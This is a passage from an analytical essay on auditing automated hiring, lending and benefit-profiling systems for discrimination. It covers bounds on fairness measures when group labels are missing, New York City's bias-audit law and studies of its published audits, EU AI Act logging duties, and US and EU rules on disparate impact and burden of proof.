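In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could have found the problem without background data. Their software groups students into clusters that differ in how often the profile rated them high risk. It divided 214,599 students in 2014 into three clusters, with high-risk rates of 3%, 19% and 50%. The researchers then used the official counts to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European background.

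The third cluster would have given an auditor a good reason to investigate. But the software clusters students by the same inputs that determine the score, so it would probably find clusters with different ratings in any such profile, whether or not the clusters matched a protected group. The cluster sizes also imply that only about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the third cluster. Holstege and colleagues say that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself.

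The government apologised in 2024. In *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable and announced a damages scheme expected to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. The case for compensation did not depend on a counterfactual about each student. The linked data cannot show whether a particular student who lived near their parents would have lived further away if the family had been of Dutch origin.

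### Changing a variable that nobody recorded

When the log records that an applicant is in group 1, the logged flag is $W_1$ and the auditor is missing only $W_0$. When the group is not recorded, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the flag is $W_0$ or $W_1$, and so has to consider changing the attribute without knowing its current value.

The table shows the effect on the loan log if there is no confounding and the auditor knows that each group has 500 members.

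| What the auditor knows about group labels | Gap in approval rates, in points | Share of decisions that depend on membership |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 20 | 20% to 60% |
| 900 of the 1,000 labels | 10 to 30 | 10% to 60% |
| Neighbourhoods that are 95% one group | 6 to 26 | 6% to 60% |
| Neighbourhoods that are 80% one group | −24 to 56 | 0% to 60% |
| Only the size of each group | −60 to 60 | 0% to 60% |

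The lower limit equals the smallest possible gap, so missing labels reduce it. In the last two rows it is zero, so the auditor can no longer show that any decision depended on group membership. If a lender keeps no record of race, it is therefore harder to show that its decisions depended on race, but no easier to rule this out, because the upper limit doesn't change. With unrestricted hidden confounding, the range is already 0% to 100%, so losing the labels cannot widen it.

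A missing protected attribute weakens claims about people with a particular record even more. If we assume monotonicity and no confounding, half of the declined applicants in group 1 would have received a loan had they been in group 0, but none of the declined applicants in group 0 would have received one had they been in group 1. Two declined applicants with the same flag can therefore have very different grounds for complaint, and we can't tell them apart without the group label.

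An inferred label is a poor substitute here, because a counterfactual about declined applicants requires knowing what share of them belong to group 1, and the census describes everyone in the neighbourhood. The census puts 80% of South's residents in group 1, but of the 190 people from South whom the lender declined, 166 (87%) belong to group 1. From the two datasets, the auditor would know only that this share is between 47% and 100%.

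It is also unclear what changing an inferred label would mean. If the auditor inferred someone's group from their surname and address, switching the label amounts to giving them a different name and a different home. If group membership also influences where people live, the address is both evidence of the person's group and something that might have been different had they belonged to another group.

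## What do audit laws ask for, and can logs supply it?

Anyone with the complete loan log can calculate its impact ratio of 0.75 without a causal graph or assumptions about hidden confounding. Some audit laws require little more than that. Others concern whether a system discriminates, which may or may not be the same question as counterfactual fairness. For each law, we need to know what the text requires, which quantity would meet that requirement, and whether a log is enough to determine it.

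### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

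A log with group labels is enough to calculate every figure this law requires. The law sets no pass mark. According to the city's guidance, it "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Readers usually judge the results of these audits by the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal hiring guidelines. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan log's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold. The rule compares groups' selection rates but does not test why those rates differ. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called it a rule of thumb.

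The required figures can still describe a tool poorly. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them belong to the first group, the ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25, but the published audit would not show this.

The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. The pooled selection rate is 45% for both sexes, giving a ratio of 1, though the ratio at each employer is 0.5.

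Ratios for small categories are also imprecise. In one of the city's worked examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The margin of error on the Asian women's 25% rate is about 25 percentage points either way, and the rules do not require the auditor to report it.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

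Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each type of comparison separately, 23% of the sets of results included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's.

The ratio divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported a ratio above 1. Most of these came from a single auditor's method of combining data, which sometimes used a different comparison group.

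Some of the data had little connection with real hiring. Three-quarters of the reports used historical records, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. In one audit based on test data, a random number function generated the applicants' scores, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. Several employers' reports based on historical records contained identical results that seemed to come from the same analysis, so a reader could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

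In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

The most serious gap was in the group labels. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of audits, and in several audits the unlabelled applicants far outnumbered the labelled ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all x unlabelled applicants belonged to one group. If n labelled members of that group applied and the tool selected s of them, the group's selection rate must satisfy

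$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

They then divided both ends by the reported rate of the most selected group. This showed that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, although most of the reported ratios were above 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, but they doubt this milder assumption holds in practice.

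The city's own example shows how easily a result can change. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, which excludes 250 people of unknown sex or race. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. The ratio for women is 0.98, and no way of assigning the 250 people to the two sexes would bring it below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues call their bounds demonstrative. The bounds are not sharp, because they hold every other group's rate fixed. For the loan log with 100 missing labels, their formula gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 0.82. If all 100 unlabelled people were declined members of group 0, that group's approval rate would fall to 68% and the ratio would be 0.90, above the formula's upper bound. An auditor who also knew that the lender had approved 50 of the 100 could narrow the range of possible ratios to 0.65 to 0.87, as we saw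 earlier. The city requires audits to report the number of unlabelled people, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend also publishing selection rates for unlabelled people and bounds on every ratio.

### Where the overclaiming happens

The law requires only group rates, but people often describe the results as if they showed much more. When the law took effect, one news headline said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor said that tools had "passed", although the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown.

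The vendor's statement is a causal claim, which no impact ratio could support. A lender that approves 70% of each group has an impact ratio of 1, yet up to 60% of its decisions could depend on group membership, even without confounding. The vendor could instead say that "the tool selected women at 98% of the rate for men, among applicants whose sex we know", which would be accurate and still useful. Gerchick and colleagues propose that legislators publish guidelines for turning audit figures into conclusions, so that auditors don't invent their own.

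### Who publishes an audit, and who checks it?

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers using the same software could have different duties.

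An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or withhold a bad result and risk a fine. Wright and colleagues suggest this discretion may help explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. This is the same selection problem as in the police records, since employers who publish may differ from those who don't.

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (June 2025), the commissioner told the city council that the enforcing agency had no particular expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had not received a significant number of complaints.

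The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 gives one reason for the low number. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line about these tools never reached the agency. The agency had also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They called the enforcement system "ineffective", and the agency agreed to most of their recommendations.

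### What the EU AI Act would put in a log

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists hiring and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Article 10 requires developers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not prescribe a metric or require anyone to establish what would have happened to a person if their race had been different. A developer could reasonably start by comparing error rates and selection rates between groups in a test set, which can be calculated from labelled data.

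Other articles cover records of the system in use. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and the organisations using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists what the logs must contain, such as the times of each use and the input that produced a match, but it has no such list for credit or hiring systems.

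The table compares these duties with what an auditor would need to calculate the bounds in earlier sections.

| What the auditor needs | What the logging rules guarantee |
|---|---|
| The decision and every input to the model | Only what counts as a relevant event |
| The version of the model | No general requirement to stamp each entry |
| The protected attribute | Nothing |
| Common causes of group membership and the inputs | Nothing |
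| People who never reached the system | Nothing |
| Later outcomes, such as repayment | Nothing, and the log may be gone before they are known |

A good developer might choose to record most of this. But a system could comply whether its log supported useful bounds or contained little more than error messages.

The attribute is missing partly because privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds an Article 4a to the Act, which allows developers of AI systems and organisations that use them to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission. The article states that it creates no obligation for the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

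The conditions on this permission protect privacy but limit what an outside auditor can do. A firm may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An independent auditor may therefore have to ask the firm to run the calculations. If a rejected applicant sues later, the firm may already have lawfully deleted the data.

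The first condition could also apply differently to the two kinds of claim. In the Dutch student grants case, anonymous group counts were enough to measure the disparity in risk ratings, so an agency in that position might not be allowed to hold individual labels. To bound the share of people with a particular record whose decision depends on ethnicity, an auditor needs counts for each combination of ethnicity, inputs and decision, and in small groups those counts could identify someone.

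The logging duties do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the main requirements for hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then generally doesn't have to meet them until its developer significantly changes its design. Some deployed models may therefore have no mandatory log for years.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets a public body that protects fundamental rights request testing of a high-risk system if the documents are insufficient. Such testing could matter more than the logs, though querying the system still wouldn't show what produced the inputs.

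### Researchers' access to platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a separate route to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can request data to study systemic risks, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. This would not cover our lender, though it could cover a social network that shows the lender's advertisements.

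Suppose researchers wanted to know whether the network showed the lender's advertisements less often to members of group 1. They could calculate any gap from exposure records with group labels. If the platform had tested two versions of its advertising system on randomly chosen users, researchers could also use the results to see how switching versions changed the gap. The European Commission's 2025 data access rules mention such test results among the data researchers may request.

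This would help to show who never applied, which is one part of the history missing from the lender's log. But like the randomised recommendations described earlier, the experiment would not vary anyone's group.

### Colorado's repealed duty and New York's insurance test

Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have gone further than New York City's. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differential treatment or impact. Because reasonable care is a standard of conduct, a company could show it through documents, testing and oversight without knowing any counterfactual.

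A more demanding provision in Colorado's law would have required users of a system to review it at least once a year to ensure that it was "not causing" algorithmic discrimination. If that meant only unlawful group disparities or direct use of a protected attribute, a log and queries could have contributed a great deal. If it meant that no decision would have differed had the person belonged to another group, almost no company could have certified it from records. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and its replacement starts in January 2027.

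New York's insurance rules address proxies without requiring that kind of certificate. In July 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on insurers' use of AI and of outside data such as consumer credit information. The department told insurers to assess whether the data or model could act as a proxy for a protected class and lead to unfair discrimination.

The assessment has three steps. The insurer first checks for disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If it finds any, it asks whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory alternative. The letter suggests measures such as impact ratios and differences in average outcomes.

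A log with group labels can supply the figures for the first step, and comparing alternative models on the same log can help with the third. The second step needs both judgment about the insurance business and evidence that the data predict claims. None of the steps requires the insurer to know why a customer had a particular credit record.

Many insurers don't collect data on race, but the letter allows them to infer membership of a protected class with accepted statistical methods. New York City bars inferred demographics from its audits. Allowing inference makes testing possible for more companies, but it brings back the uncertainty described in the previous section, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that there is no adverse effect.

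### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. Audits based on impact ratios are mainly relevant to disparate impact.

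Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact rules. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports on a June 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office rejects the EEOC's guidelines because they allow for liability based on disparate effects alone. It argues that the law should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

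The EEOC's enforcement plan now gives priority to disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, abandoned disparate impact in discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

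The four-fifths rule may also lose its official source. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the plan to rescind the hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and the EEOC expected the change not to affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

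New York City's own rules set the formula for the impact ratio, so it does not depend on the federal guidelines. But the city defines the categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC on a form called the EEO-1. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026), in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, report that the agency voted in July to propose ending that form and the record-keeping rules that support it. If the EEOC ends them, the city may need to rewrite its definition, and fewer employers may have the data for an audit.

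These changes leave the statute in place, and workers can still sue under it. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions remain one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated tools.

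### What does "because of" mean?

Title VII forbids employers from treating people worse "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court described the usual test for "because of" as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. This test resembles counterfactual fairness, but courts apply it to what the employer did, not to everything that shaped the applicant's life.

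Suppose an employer used our lender's rule to screen job applicants, with the flag as part of a background check. Since the rule never uses group membership, a claim of disparate treatment based only on the rule would fail in all three worlds. (A plaintiff could still argue that the employer chose the rule in order to exclude group 1, but the log does not record motives.)

If the employer used the harsher lender's rule, which favours flagged applicants from group 0, the rule would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. A log of every input, or a set of queries, would reveal the rule. Title VII also lets a plaintiff establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, it can avoid damages but not the finding of a violation.

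In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity, so the relevant counterfactual changes the practice rather than the person's race. Without the background check, the employer would accept everyone and the 20-point gap would disappear. The log and the rule are enough to show this, and the result is the same in Worlds 1, 2 and 3.

The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Neither side has to prove how many applicants would have received a different flag if they had belonged to the other group.

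The Office of Legal Counsel wants to change this. Knappenberger reports that the office would require plaintiffs to show "robust causality", a phrase the Supreme Court used in a 2015 housing case. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice, not external factors, caused the disparity. The office would also presume that screening methods such as background checks are related to the job.

Whether the calculation above still works depends on what counts as an external factor. It works if the phrase excludes only disparities that would exist without the practice. If the phrase also covers the reasons flags are more common in group 1, the plaintiff in World 1 would lose because the closed factories caused the debts. The plaintiff in World 2 could lose too, because whatever made group membership lead to debt happened before the employer saw the application. Then even perfect knowledge of every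 counterfactual might not help. So I think the legal definition of the practice's effect matters more than the width of any interval.

### What can plaintiffs obtain in Mobley v. Workday?

A lawsuit can obtain evidence that no audit law makes public. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that employers rejected him every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over seek to join a collective age-discrimination claim.

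Federal rules let each side demand evidence that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. The plaintiffs can ask for applicants' records, scores, model versions, internal tests and possibly access to the software. Workday can object to the cost or ask the judge to restrict who sees its trade secrets, so the plaintiffs may not get everything they ask for. Employers may be the only ones who have some records, such as the reasons for a final decision.

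With scores and ages, an expert could calculate how often each tool recommended older and younger applicants. If the forms did not ask for age, the expert could estimate it from graduation dates. With access to the software, the expert could also change those dates and see whether the scores changed. Neither test would show what experience a 55-year-old applicant would have had at 30, but the claim does not require that evidence. For a disparate-impact claim about age, the employer must prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

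### Who loses when the interval includes zero?

A causal interval sometimes matters. For example, a plaintiff might argue that the employer's parent company also ran the credit bureau and that the bureau's staff flagged members of group 1 more readily. The effect of group membership on the flags would then be part of the alleged discrimination. If the interval for that effect includes zero, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

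| Setting | Who has the burden | Likely result if there is no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination claim | The plaintiff must show discrimination is more likely than not | The plaintiff loses |
| EU equality claim, at the start | The claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination | The claimant loses |
| EU equality claim, once the claimant has done so | The respondent must prove there was no discrimination | The respondent loses |
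| New York insurance letter | The insurer must justify its use of the data or model | The insurer should not rely on the interval |
| New York City bias audit | Nobody has to prove or disprove discrimination | No consequence under the audit law |

The phrase "more likely than not" can also lead people to misread an interval. With a sensitivity parameter of 2, the effect of group membership on group 1's approval rate in the loan log was between −30 and 0 points. Nearly the whole interval is negative, but we can't conclude from this that a negative effect is probable without a prior.

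An individual plaintiff faces a further difficulty. Without confounding, at least 50% of flagged applicants in group 1 would have been unflagged in group 0, which equals the courts' threshold but does not exceed it. If group 1's flag rate were 45% instead of 40%, this lower limit would be (45 − 20)/45, or 56%, and every flagged applicant in group 1 could cite a figure above the threshold. The figure would be the same for all of them, including those who would have been flagged anyway. Allowing for hidden confounding could bring the lower limit below 50%.

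EU law eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof earlier. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, a claimant needs to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then disprove it. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the European Court of Justice held that if workers could not tell how their employer set their wages, and women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate.

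This gives employers a reason to keep good records. Where the plaintiff has the burden of proof throughout, however, a company may benefit from recording less, because each missing column widens the interval or makes it impossible to calculate. US courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence it had a duty to keep. But a company that never recorded applicants' race or its model's version has not destroyed anything, and unless a law required those records, their absence will usually weaken the plaintiff's case.
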